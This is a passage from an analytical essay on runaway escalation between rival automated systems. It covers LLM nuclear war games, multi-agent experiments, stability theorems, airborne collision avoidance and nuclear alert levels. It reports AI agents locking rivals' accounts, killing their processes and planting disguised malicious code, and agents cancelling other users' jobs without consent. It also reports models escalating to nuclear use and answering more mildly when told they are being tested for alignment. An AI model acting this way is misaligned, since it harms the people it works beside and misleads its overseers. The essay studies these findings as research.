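The most detailed of these war games is in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each model played each of the others six times and a copy of itself once. Every turn, both sides simultaneously chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. They could see all earlier turns, so each side could respond to its opponent's previous move but not its current one.

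Payne scored each action: 125 for nuclear signalling such as alerts, 450 for the first use of tactical nuclear weapons, 850 for a threat of strategic nuclear attack and 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. The models read only descriptions of the actions. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and at least one reached the level of strategic threats in 76 per cent. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list, even when losing.

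Payne counted 268 moves at the nuclear level and found that the opponent de-escalated afterwards only 25 per cent of the time. This could mean that threats provoke escalation, but an opponent that already intended to escalate would also seldom de-escalate, so the figure alone doesn't show that the opponent was reacting. Games that put different players in the same scenario, a dispute over an alliance, are more informative.

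| Players | Highest action by either side | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Claude and Gemini | 850 | 16 turns |
| GPT-5.2 and Claude | 575 | 19 turns |
| GPT-5.2 and a copy of itself | 125 | 40 turns |

GPT-5.2 never went above 250 in this scenario, so the 575 in the second row was Claude's. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was a nearly passive opponent, but Claude still escalated against it. In another of these games, Claude announced nuclear posturing and then chose a strategic nuclear threat. That looks more like the forceful model than the reactive one.

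Claude may have been playing to win under the game's rules more than showing a general preference for force. The side that takes the more extreme action gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead wins the game. A passive opponent would therefore not be a neutral test, because holding back lets the other side gain territory.

Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behavior more than any opponent did. The median of its highest action rose from 175 in games without a deadline to 900 in games with one. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate the two influences, but neither is a response to the other side's moves. The change also misled opponents. In one game, GPT-5.2 had mostly held back for 18 turns, and Gemini predicted a conventional attack on the last turn, citing GPT-5.2's habit of doing less than it announced.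 GPT-5.2 chose a large nuclear strike instead. Gemini's observations were accurate, but they stopped predicting GPT-5.2's behavior when conditions changed.

The simulated accidents, which were meant to represent the fog of war, may provide the best measure of how strongly models react to their opponents. The program occasionally replaced a model's chosen action with a more extreme one, and the opponent didn't know that this was an accident. Two such accidents turned GPT-5.2's choices into all-out nuclear war. Only Gemini chose that action deliberately, and it did so once. Like Raushenbakh's stray signal, these accidents are disturbances that neither side intended. Researchers could estimate the gain directly by comparing the opponent's next move after an accident with its next move in similar turns without one. Accidents occurred in 86 per cent of the games and Payne has published the full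 results, so other researchers could attempt this without running new games.

No one seems to have replicated these results yet. The three games between copies of the same model used different scenarios, so even the contrast between a seven-turn nuclear conflict for two Claudes and 40 quiet turns for two GPT-5.2s is based on one game per model.

In an earlier study with similar results, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had language models run eight simulated nations, choosing among 27 actions over 14 days. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, all five models tested in that study escalated, even from a neutral start. The most aggressive model was the only one not trained on human ratings of its answers. Since the others faced the same set-up, its greater aggression probably reflects the model's own tendencies.

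*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) simulated a dispute over Greenland, and its results fit the reactive model better. Games that began with escalation tended to escalate further, and games that began cooperatively tended to stay cooperative. But the same cause could have made both the first move and the later ones aggressive. Wording that primed the models for coercion raised the share of escalatory actions from 10.7 to 28.6 per cent, and a reminder of binding international law brought it back to 10.9 per cent.

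### Wars that start before anyone can reply

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) tested GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini in a game with two actions, attack or do nothing. Each model played against copies of itself for up to ten periods, and any attack ended the game. A player did best by attacking an opponent that did nothing and worst by doing nothing when attacked. Mutual restraint was better for both players than mutual attack. Chupilkin ran each version of the game 80 times.

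| Version | Games that ended in war | Wars that began in period 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two players, length unknown | 52 | 51 |
| Three players, length unknown | 65 | 59 |
| Two players who know that the game has ten periods | 80 | 60 |
| Two players who can send messages, length unknown | 34 | 33 |

Almost all the wars in the basic version began before either player had seen the other do anything, so no feedback loop could have caused them. They are closer to Schelling's reciprocal fear of surprise attack, in which each side acts on what it expects the other to do. GPT-5 gave this reason explicitly, explaining that an attack ruled out the worst result. Claude Sonnet, by contrast, started no wars in the basic version, while GPT-5 went to war in 96 per cent of its games across all four versions.

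Chupilkin credits the drop in wars in the last row to signalling and reciprocity. The timing doesn't fit this explanation well, because messages reached the other player only in the next period. They couldn't have prevented wars in period 1, yet those wars fell from 51 to 33. The models must have responded to the statement in their instructions that they would be able to talk. That might mean that a hotline helps before anyone uses it, or only that mentioning messages in a prompt primes a model to cooperate.

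*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models without an opponent. The models answered single questions based on 151 expert-written scenarios, giving about 380,000 answers in all. In the escalation scenarios, they chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, depending on the model. No model chose nuclear use itself in more than 1.9 per cent.

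This is far below the 95 per cent of games in Payne, but the two figures count different things. Payne's games contained 31 decisions on average, counting both sides. If each decision carried an independent 1.9 per cent chance of nuclear use, the chance of at least one in a game would be

1 − 0.981³¹ ≈ 0.45

So the length of the games alone could make a rare choice a common outcome. The rest of the gap may come from how the players react to each other, rules that reward escalation, or differences in the models and scenarios.

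*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) comes closest to testing how much a model's choice depends on what its opponent has done. It gives the model nine prewritten rounds of escalation and lets it choose only the tenth move. The study was designed to compare prompts in different languages, so it kept everything else fixed. A second version with nine calm rounds would provide the missing comparison with very little extra work.

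### RAND's game with human players

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a 2020 report by the US research institute RAND, describes a war game in which people commanded forces with autonomous systems. The systems' speed led to escalation the players had not intended. To show resolve, players also changed how much autonomy their systems had. This matters for the flash-war claim because it suggests that commanders might loosen human control during a crisis, when a mistake would be most dangerous. Payne cites experimental work suggesting that threats backed by automated systems may be more believable when people have less control over the systems, which would give commanders a reason to loosen control.

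RAND calls its study exploratory, and a single game can't show how often such escalation would happen or whether slower machines would have prevented it. People also behave differently in games than they would outside them. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* notes that war games have few runs, many uncontrolled variables and a strong bias toward action. Still, RAND's game covers deterrence between people and machines, while games with a model on each side test only deterrence between machines. A Sasakawa Peace Foundation article on RAND's game predicts that people will deter machines and machines will deter people, in addition to machines deterring each other.

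### Agents that work for different people

Outside the military, researchers have started to test AI agents that act for separate owners. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared groups in which each user had their own agent to groups in which a single agent, the coordinator, served everyone. It tested five models in 77 scenarios across four settings, where users shared a computing budget, a queue for merging software changes before a deadline, a clinic's full calendar, or a group order or booking.

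The table shows how well the groups did with two of the models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The agents could message each other. The figures for the first two settings are shares of the best possible result. The clinic figures are the share of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without another patient permanently losing theirs.

| Setting | Opus 5, separate agents | Opus 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, coordinator |
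|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| Software queue | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
| Clinic | 71% | 84% | 65% | 74% |

In the fourth setting, one user made a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish, and the coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the separate agents did.

Separate ownership therefore made things worse in every setting, but mostly not through escalation. Many of the agents sharing the computing budget did nothing. With Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66 per cent in groups of four to 10 per cent in groups of sixteen. But GPT and Qwen agents stopped or cut back other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. All of them faced the same shortage, so the difference again lies in the model.

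Delays in reading messages caused trouble in the group orders because the agent placing the order was acting on outdated information. In at least 94 per cent of completed runs, someone had sent that agent the special request, but the agent had seen it before ordering in only 47 to 67 per cent of runs. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 games and blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, 73 per cent succeeded, compared with 46 per cent when they reran the games without the block.

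The coordinator's advantage in the clinic was not inevitable. Stricter instructions about booking patients and acting on information raised the separate Opus 5 agents' results from 71 to 95 per cent, above the ordinary coordinator, so much of the shortfall came from the agents' habits. More communication didn't always help. On the runs that allow a comparison, Opus 5 agents did better without a message channel (81 per cent) than with one (70 per cent).

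### A turf war between copies

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes the clearest case of AI agents provoking one another. Three copies of one Claude model were each assigned to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. As with the aims of the radio and the jammer, no final state could satisfy all three tasks, because the program could run in only one of the languages.

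The agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They locked one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down competing programs, and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's work. An agent working alone would have had no reason to do this, so the conflict arose from their interaction. It is harder to tell how much each agent was retaliating and how much it was using force to complete its task. A run with a rival that overwrote the program once and then did nothing would help distinguish these motives, but Anthropic doesn't report one.

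The outcome depended on the model. In 120 runs for each model, Mythos 5 reached a truce 98 per cent of the time, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. The agents that made peace had recognised that their instructions conflicted and that nobody was hostile. But every agent in a run was a copy of the same model, and a truce required all three to agree. A party that picks a peaceable model can't choose its rival's, and these runs didn't test how Mythos 5 would fare against Sonnet 4.6.

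Copies of the same model pose another danger because they tend to make the same choice at the same time. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents that shared a limited system checked it up to 30 times a second to get their own jobs through. One run produced 2.4 million requests and 117 accepted jobs. If many owners use the same model, their systems may all reach their limits together, like the firms in the earlier example that withdraw from a market.

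### What the experiments leave out

A model in a simulation has nothing at stake, and small changes in wording can alter what it does. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models how willing they were to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average answer was 20.7. Adding one sentence telling the models they were being tested for alignment with human values lowered it to 7.3, and every model's average fell.

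The sentence also changed which factor affected the answers most. That factor was the chance of success in 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, and civilian casualties in 12 of them with it. An armed force that tested its own system, or a copy of its opponent's, could therefore get answers in testing that the system would not give in use. Answers also vary when the wording stays the same. Jensen and colleagues put each escalation question to a model five times, with the options in random order, and all five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the questions.

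Little is publicly known about the systems that armed forces use. Payne writes that militaries already use AI for logistics, intelligence analysis and decision support. Jensen and colleagues write that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. They add that language models may still shape the assessments and options that reach those people.

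The pledges cover only the last step in Raushenbakh's table, not the extra observation, support work or higher readiness with which the escalation he describes begins. Public evidence doesn't show how far any government has automated these earlier steps, or whether the AI systems of two rivals already react to each other.

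## When joint behaviour can be guaranteed and when it cannot

Even if many simulated crises end well, the next one may not. A guarantee requires a proof that covers every disturbance within stated limits, including untested ones. Teel and colleagues trace the main ideas for such proofs to work by G. Zames, I. W. Sandberg and V. M. Popov in the late 1950s and early 1960s. Their methods predict how a feedback loop will behave using only rough information about its parts, which is usually all that rivals have.

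### The small-gain theorem

The small-gain theorem states that two stable systems are also stable together if their gains multiply to less than 1. Schuster (2024), in *Nonlinear Systems and Control*, proves it in a few lines. Let p be A's gain and q be B's. Let a be the size of everything A receives up to some moment, and b the size of everything B receives. If an outside disturbance of size d enters at A, then A receives the disturbance plus B's output, and B receives A's output:

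a ≤ d + qb

b ≤ pa

Putting the second line into the first gives a ≤ d + pqa. If pq is below 1, this means that

a ≤ d / (1 − pq)

With both gains at 0.9, the product is 0.81, so A's total input is at most 1/0.19, or about 5.3 times the disturbance.

The earlier sum over trips round the loop gave the same expression, but only for systems that always respond in fixed proportion. The theorem also covers systems with thresholds, memory or rules that change from day to day, as long as their responses stay within the stated gains. A delay changes when a signal arrives but not how large it is, so the bound holds however late each side responds. The impedance tests for power converters apply the same condition at each frequency.

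Real command systems are never completely idle, and Schuster's version allows for a fixed amount of activity that continues without any input. Suppose each side flies one unit of routine patrols and both gains are 0.9. Each side could then receive up to (1 + 0.9)/0.19 = 10 units of input with no outside disturbance. The pair would be stable, but could be up to ten times as busy as it would be with the patrols alone.

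The theorem requires each gain to be an upper limit on its system's response to every possible input. If gains rise on high alert, as Bracken feared, peacetime figures cannot guarantee stability after a disturbance large enough to put both sides on high alert.

The condition is sufficient for stability but not necessary. The proof assumes that every response adds to the one before, which isn't true of some pairs of systems, so a pair with a product above 1 may still be stable.

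### Systems that work against each other

Take two systems that each respond to a lasting input with twice as much activity, so that the product of their gains is 4. A's activity raises B's, but B's activity pushes A's down:

x′ = −0.5x − y + d

y′ = −0.5y + x

A lasting disturbance of 1 would take A to 2 if B did nothing. When the two are coupled, the same disturbance makes A settle at 0.4 and B at 0.8 after some oscillation. The passivity theorem can guarantee that they settle, but the small-gain theorem can't.

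Passivity, its central idea, comes from electrical circuits. A resistor, coil or capacitor can store energy or lose it as heat, but never give out more than it has taken in. The power flowing into such a part is voltage times current. By analogy, a system with input u and output y is passive if the running total of u times y is always at least as large as the increase in some stored quantity, which need not be measurable.

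Suppose A and B are both passive, and that B's output counts against A. A's input is then d − y and B's input is x, where x and y are the two outputs. The power that flows into the pair is

(d − y)x + xy = dx

The terms for the exchange between A and B cancel, so only the outside disturbance can add energy. Each system also loses energy at a rate of at least 0.5 times its output squared, so the energy measure of their joint output is at most 1/0.5 = 2 times that of the disturbance, even though the loop gain is 4.

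Schuster also shows that two passive systems coupled in this way form a passive pair. More passive systems can therefore join one at a time on the same terms, without anyone rechecking those already coupled. Limits on gain don't have this advantage. For example, the earlier group of identical systems became unstable when a fifth joined.

Unlike the small-gain theorem, this theorem requires the systems to oppose each other, and its guarantee can fail when responses are delayed. If B's activity pushed A's up in the example, both would grow without limit. Raushenbakh's alert systems push each other in the same direction, so the theorem does not apply to them. Delay matters because a late response can put energy into the loop. In the example, the swings grow instead of dying out once the total delay around the loop exceeds about 1.2 units of time.

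### Promises that depend on each other

Engineers who build a system from separately written parts often use contracts, which state what each part will do if its surroundings behave in a certain way. Each team can then check its own part alone, and a further proof combines the contracts. *The KeYmaera X Theorem Prover* describes a program that checks proofs about machines whose software controls physical motion. The program can also combine proofs about separate parts into a proof about the whole system.

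Contracts can become circular, although they look well suited to separate parties. Suppose A promises to stay at or below alert level 2 as long as B does, and B makes the same promise in return. Both promises hold if both sides stay at or below level 2. They also hold if both sides go to war, because each promise applies only while the other side stays at or below level 2.

Teel and colleagues give an extreme mathematical example in which two systems, A and B, feed each other, and each instantly outputs exactly what it receives. Without a disturbance, any level of activity satisfies both rules. If a disturbance of size 1 is added to A's input, no level does, because A's output would have to exceed B's by 1 and also equal it.

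The promises can avoid circularity if each depends only on the other party's past behaviour. A might promise to stay at or below level 2 for the next hour if B has done so until now, and B might promise the same. If both start at or below level 2, they stay there indefinitely. However, a single accidental move to level 3 releases both parties for good.

A better contract is unconditional. Each party could promise that its activity will never exceed 0.9 times the activity it observes, plus a fixed allowance for patrols. The small-gain theorem combines promises of this kind. Under them, an accident by one side raises the other's permitted response by only a limited amount. The Gao-Rexford conditions for internet routing avoid circularity differently, because a network's customer routes depend only on networks below it.

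### What one party can guarantee alone

Schuster points out that the pair can be stable however large one gain is, provided the other is small enough. If A's designers know an upper limit on B's gain, they can therefore guarantee stability without B's help by making A's gain small enough. Raushenbakh's conclusion that neither party can guarantee the behaviour of the combined system is thus too strong as a general mathematical claim.

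| Upper limit on B's gain | A's gain must be below | A's gain if a disturbance may at most double | A's response to 10 units of activity by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.5 |

The last column uses the gain in the column before it and shows how much deterrence A gives up for the guarantee. A rule that responds weakly to B's reactions also responds weakly to B's real preparations for an attack, unless A can tell the two apart. If B's leaders learn of the rule, they may expect to get much further before A does anything serious. A government that can survive a first strike and retaliate afterwards can accept this more easily than one that fears losing its forces in the first minutes.

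Deterrence also makes it hard for A to believe that B's gain has a low limit. B wants A to think that it will respond forcefully to any threat, so it has a reason to exaggerate its gain. A's designers may then have to plan for a limit of 5 when the true gain is 1, and give up far more than necessary to get the guarantee.

A could instead cap its response, for example by never going above level 3 because of danger signs alone. This requires no knowledge of B, but it guarantees only A's own behaviour. If B's gain is 2, A's level 3 is enough to take B to level 6, which is nuclear war in Raushenbakh's table.

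If A knows no limit on B's gain, no response to B is weak enough to guarantee stability. Even if A's gain is only 0.01, B's could be above 100. Only a system that ignores B completely is safe against every possible B. Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem is similar in form because it also concerns a rule that has to work without information about what the others want.

Raushenbakh is therefore right about parties that know nothing reliable about each other. But he overstated the problem by attributing it to the secrecy of the whole design. A needs only one trustworthy number about B's system, not B's software, provided that the number still holds in a crisis.

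### Collision avoidance in the air

Physics limits how fast an aircraft can climb or dive, and others can roughly estimate that limit from the aircraft's type. Airliners also carry a system that relies on a common standard, which makes them the best working example of joint behaviour between machines with separate owners.

The Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) is a last resort that works independently of air traffic control. It tracks other aircraft by their transponders, devices that answer radio queries with the aircraft's altitude. According to EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025), it typically warns the pilots 20 to 48 seconds before the closest approach. If the danger remains 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach, it issues a "resolution advisory" that tells them how fast to climb or descend.

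If both aircraft have the system, their units agree on directions over a radio data link. *Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS)*, an article on the aviation safety site SKYbrary, explains that this makes the two manoeuvres complementary, so that one aircraft climbs and the other descends. The pair therefore has two stable outcomes, depending on which aircraft climbs. Either is acceptable as long as both units use the same rule to choose, so the standard gives priority to the aircraft with the lower transponder address. This stops both units from choosing the same direction and then both switching.

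By law, aircraft must follow a common rule. A regulation from the European Union (2025) requires turbine-powered aeroplanes that weigh more than 5,700 kilograms at take-off or may carry more than 19 passengers to use either version 7.1 of the established software or a newer system called ACAS Xa. The newer system chooses its advice differently, but *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV*, from ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, requires it to remain fully compatible with the old one. Owners can therefore replace their equipment without everyone else having to do the same.

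### What researchers have proved about it

ACAS X, the family of systems that includes ACAS Xa, chooses its advice from a table computed in advance. The table divides possible encounters into more than 29 million regions, far too many to verify directly. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2017) instead worked out the positions and speeds from which a pilot following each kind of advice would always avoid a near collision. They defined a near collision as coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. They checked the proof with KeYmaera X, then compared these safe regions with the advice in the real table.

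In some cases the table gave advice that the proof did not support. Jeannin and colleagues explain that the designers had to balance safety against the need to limit unnecessary alarms, so not every mismatch was an oversight. The developers could still use the comparison to see exactly where to look, which they might not have learned from testing a sample of encounters.

Their proof assumes that the pilot responds within a few seconds, with an acceleration of at least a quarter of gravity, and that the other aircraft keeps flying straight. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, dropped the last assumption. They treated the encounter as a game between two players who decide independently, and proved that under stated conditions there is always a manoeuvre that avoids a near collision, whatever the other pilot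 does.

The main condition for guaranteeing separation is a limit on the other aircraft's acceleration. Suppose two aircraft are at the same height and one starts to climb with an acceleration of a quarter of gravity. If the other flies level, they are 100 feet apart after about 5 seconds. If the other climbs after it at an eighth of gravity, reaching that separation takes about 7 seconds. If the other also climbs at a quarter of gravity, they stay at the same height. Cleaveland and colleagues acknowledge that no strategy can guarantee escape from an aircraft that is strictly more manoeuvrable.

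One party can make this guarantee even if its opponent doesn't cooperate, which Raushenbakh thought impossible for command systems. The guarantee depends on a physical limit that the opponent can't change with a software update. The gain of an alert system has no such limit, since any government can decide overnight to respond to one bomber with fifty.

### The Überlingen collision

On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 cargo plane flying from Bergamo to Brussels collided over Überlingen in southern Germany. All 71 people aboard died, according to *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's accident investigators. Both aircraft had collision avoidance systems, which had given them complementary advice.

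Learmount, writing for the aviation news site FlightGlobal, describes the sequence using the flight recorders and control tapes. The air traffic controller told the Tupolev to descend quickly, and its crew began to do so within seven seconds. Their collision avoidance system then issued an advisory to climb. One of the crew pointed this out, and another answered that the controller was guiding them down. Seven seconds after the advisory, the controller repeated the order to descend, which may have led the crew to keep descending. The Boeing's crew had meanwhile followed their own system's advisory to descend. Twenty-eight seconds after its first advisory, the Tupolev's system issued another to climb faster, and the aircraft collided eight seconds later.

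Jeannin and colleagues attribute the accident to conflicting advice from the collision avoidance system and air traffic control. The two units had coordinated correctly, but the combined system also included two crews and a controller, and no common rule covered all of them. According to Aviation Safety Network, the investigators found that the published rules for using the collision avoidance system were "not standardised, incomplete and partially contradictory". FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that national regulators and equipment makers had interpreted the international rules differently. The investigators also criticised the Swiss air traffic control company, which had for years let one controller work alone at night.

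EUROCONTROL's guide now states clearly that pilots must follow the system's advice even against a controller's instruction, unless this would endanger the aircraft, and must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. Once a pilot reports such advice, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path. Yet the guide notes that pilots do not always comply.

Breaking a coordination agreement can be more dangerous than having none. EUROCONTROL warns that if one crew ignores coordinated advice, the other aircraft's system may protect it less well than it would against an aircraft with no such system, because its advice was chosen to work with the first aircraft moving in the opposite direction. Designers can reduce this danger by letting the units reverse their advice. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS II version 7.1* (2014) lists flaws in the reversal rules among the reasons for replacing version 7.0,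 which had been compulsory in Europe since 2000. Version 7.1 became compulsory there in December 2015.

Military interceptions show the limits of the agreement. EUROCONTROL's guide says that fighters must use special transponder procedures when they intercept an airliner, because its collision avoidance system might otherwise treat them as a threat. The airliner could then climb or dive, which the fighter pilots might interpret as unfriendly. As in Raushenbakh's argument, one system's routine safety response would become a danger sign for the other. The standard handles this by preventing the airliner's system from responding automatically to the fighters, so the airliner loses that protection against the aircraft nearest to it.

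### Questions that no algorithm can settle

The theorems so far give conditions under which a pair of systems is safe. For a large class of systems, however, no program can determine for every pair of rule sets whether the coupled system stays within limits.

A simple example shows where the difficulty comes from. Suppose either of two rules can determine the next levels of A and B. Rule 1 sets A to twice B's current level and B to zero. Rule 2 sets B to twice A's current level and A to zero. As matrices, rule 1 has the rows (0 2) and (0 0), and rule 2 has the rows (0 0) and (2 0). The table gives the levels of A and B, in that order.

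| Step | Rule 1 every time | Rule 2 every time | Rules 1 and 2 in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 1 | 2, 0 | 0, 2 | 2, 0 |
| 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 4 |
| 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 8, 0 |
| 4 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 16 |

Either rule alone ends all activity in two steps, but when the rules alternate, activity grows fourfold every two steps. Correspondingly, each rule's matrix squared is zero, while the matrix for rule 1 times the matrix for rule 2 has a 4 in its top left corner. Someone who tested each rule separately would therefore find both safe.

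The alternation is easy to spot in this example, but in larger systems the dangerous order may be long and irregular. Blondel and Tsitsiklis (2000), in *The boundedness of all products of a pair of matrices is undecidable*, proved that no algorithm can determine, for every pair of matrices with fractions as entries, whether every possible product of them stays bounded. Any program would give a wrong answer or run forever on some pairs, however much computing power it had.

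Blondel and Tsitsiklis based their proof on a problem already known to be undecidable. A machine moves at random among a fixed number of states, with odds that depend on each letter it reads. The problem is to determine whether any sequence of letters gives the machine more than a threshold chance, say 50 per cent, of ending in a particular set of states. They wrote the machine's moves as matrices and added another matrix that restarts the machine and multiplies the result by 1 over the threshold, here 2. If some sequence gives a 55 per cent chance, each reading and restart multiplies the product by 1.1, so it grows more than a hundredfold after 50 rounds. If no sequence gives more than a 50 per cent chance, the restarts never produce growth. A program that could always tell whether such products stay bounded could therefore also solve the machine problem, which no program can do.

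The result holds even for six matrices with nine rows each, or three with twenty, according to *Undecidability of consistency of generalized probabilistic theories* (2026), a physics paper that relies on it. Blondel and Tsitsiklis show how to combine several matrices into two larger ones, which turns the six into a pair with 54 rows each. *Undecidable problems associated with variational quantum algorithms* (2025) applies related results to the training of quantum computers, so the obstacle also arises outside control theory.

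Blondel and Tsitsiklis also extend the result to a single system that follows one matrix when a certain combination of its variables is zero or more and another when it is negative. No algorithm can determine, for every system of this kind, whether activity stays bounded from every starting point. Many command systems similarly switch rules at a threshold.

### Why particular systems can still be proved safe

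No single method solves every case of an undecidable problem, but many individual cases are easy. If the 2s in the two rules above were 0.9s, each step would reduce the larger of the two levels by at least 10 per cent, whichever rule applied, so both levels would shrink towards zero in every possible sequence. The small-gain theorem similarly relies on a single measure of size that can't keep growing.

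Blondel and Tsitsiklis point out that the fastest possible growth rate can be calculated to any desired accuracy, using upper and lower bounds that move closer together as the matrix products get longer. A finite calculation will therefore confirm that a system shrinks, if it does so by a clear margin. It may not settle the question for systems at the boundary between growth and decay, but a sensible designer would avoid these. The calculation can still be very slow, because even two matrices give more than a billion products of length 30.

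Blondel and Tsitsiklis note that the question is decidable for matrices with whole-number entries, and *Efficient algorithms for deciding the type of growth of products* gives a simple test for those without negative entries. Raushenbakh's table is even easier to analyse because each system is at rest or at one of six levels, so the pair has only 49 joint states. Anyone who knew both sets of rules could work out by hand what follows from each state. Real alert systems have more states, but when the set of levels is fixed, the main obstacle is secrecy about the rules, not undecidability.

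Testing repeating patterns one after another cannot guarantee stability. In *Switched systems that are periodically stable may be unstable*, Blondel, Theys and Vladimirov proved that there are two 2×2 matrices for which activity dies out under every repeating pattern of applying them, but not under some endless sequence that never repeats. Engineers testing such a system this way would see the activity die out every time and never find the exception, however long they continued.

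### What a proof leaves open

A proof of how a system will behave applies only to the system as specified. On 5 October 1960, the American warning system reported a massive Soviet missile attack with 99.9 per cent certainty because a radar in Greenland had detected the rising moon. Borning notes that a proof that the software met its specification would not have helped, since nobody had thought of the moon when writing the specification. The problem is worse for a combined system, because each team would have to specify how its own system should respond to anything the other might do.

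Software also changes after the proof is complete. Borning cites estimates that each correction or update has a 20 to 50 per cent chance of introducing a new error. At 20 per cent, and if the chances are independent, ten updates have an 89 per cent chance of introducing at least one error. An error-free update can also raise the gain, for example when a new government wants a firmer response, and any guarantee that relied on the old limit then no longer holds.

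Aviation deals with this by fixing the permitted versions in law and approving equipment before it flies. Engineers can also add monitors, programs that check whether a running system still behaves as the proof assumed. A monitor on A's side can detect that B has responded more strongly than the limit allows, but only after the response has happened, and A still doesn't know why.

Before a crisis, A can do even less to confirm the limit. If B promises a gain of no more than 0.5, one clear response above that figure disproves the promise, but smaller responses, however many, can't show that B's system will follow the same rules on high alert. The two sides can't safely test this together, because a realistic test would put both forces on high alert at the same time.

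## What rivals can do to weaken the link

Rivals can make a runaway less likely even if they cannot prove that their combined system is safe. They can respond less strongly, take more time, learn more about each other, or agree on a way to interrupt both systems at once. Governments and stock exchanges have tried most of these measures, though governments have seldom done so during a crisis.

### Lower alert levels

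The small-gain theorem implies that one side can stabilise the pair on its own by responding weakly enough. For nuclear forces, this mostly means keeping fewer weapons ready to launch at short notice, so that a sign of danger can only trigger a smaller response.

*Reducing Alert Rates of Nuclear Weapons* (Kristensen and McKinzie, 2012), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, estimated that the United States had 921 warheads on alert and Russia 893. Kristensen and McKinzie call the reasoning behind these numbers circular, since each country keeps forces on alert because the other does. Similarly, each of Raushenbakh's two systems stayed at level 3 because the other did, even after the stray signal had gone.

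In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush took all US strategic bombers off alert and ordered short-range nuclear weapons off ships, without waiting for negotiations. Eight days later the Soviet Union announced that it would take such weapons off its own ships, and Russian bombers also came off alert. In 1995 NATO lengthened the notice its nuclear-capable aircraft needed from minutes to weeks, and in 2002 to months. Kristensen and McKinzie found that none of these steps had proved destabilising. But the first ones came as the Cold War was ending, so they are little evidence of what would happen if one side stood down during a worsening rivalry.

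A side can also make its precautions less visible, for example by relying on submarines already at sea. These give little outward sign when their crews become more alert. This weakens the loop but not the mutual fear Schelling described.

The main objection to lower alert levels is that they could lead to a race to raise them again. If both sides have taken the warheads off their missiles and one notices the other putting them back, it will hurry to do the same, and whoever finishes first has a reason to strike before the other is ready. A US assistant secretary of defense told Congress in 1999 that re-alerting "could very easily set off a dangerous chain of events". The 2010 US nuclear review kept the existing alert levels partly for this reason.

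Kristensen and McKinzie reply that rivals could already race to ready their weapons in a crisis. Existing plans would send more submarines to sea, disperse bombers and load extra warheads, and the other side could take these steps for preparations to attack. They conclude that a race would be just as destabilising today, but this overstates the case. If each side has 900 warheads ready and one readies another 100, its ready force grows by a ninth, whereas if both start from zero, that side has the only warheads ready.

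Their second reply, that winning the race is worth little if the loser can still retaliate, is stronger. They calculated that 88 American and 37 Russian warheads would survive a surprise attack if all forces were off alert, and estimated that 37 Russian warheads on US cities could cause more than 115 million casualties. This also answers the simpler worry that slow forces invite attack, provided that an attacker believes the numbers. However, the calculation describes the forces of 2012 and assumes a surprise attack in peacetime, not a crisis in which both sides have begun to re-arm.

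Kristensen and McKinzie accept that some forces are more prone to such a race than others. Missiles with several warheads each are the most prone to it, because one attacking warhead can destroy many. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic weapons, capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads until it expired in February 2026. If either side now loads more warheads onto each missile, standing down will become riskier for that side.

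### Human approval

Requiring a person to approve each use of force delays the response. In a reinforcing loop, the delay slows escalation but doesn't lower the loop gain. The person lowers the gain only by sometimes refusing. Officers can refuse for reasons that no designer put into the software, as Petrov did in 1983.

Such judgement takes time. Kristensen and McKinzie quote the limits given by a group that included James Cartwright, a former commander of US nuclear forces:

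| Stage | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| Warning teams decide whether an attack is real | As little as 3 minutes |
| Commanders brief the president on the options | As little as 30 seconds |
| The president decides | At most 12 minutes |
| Crews launch missiles from silos | 2 minutes |

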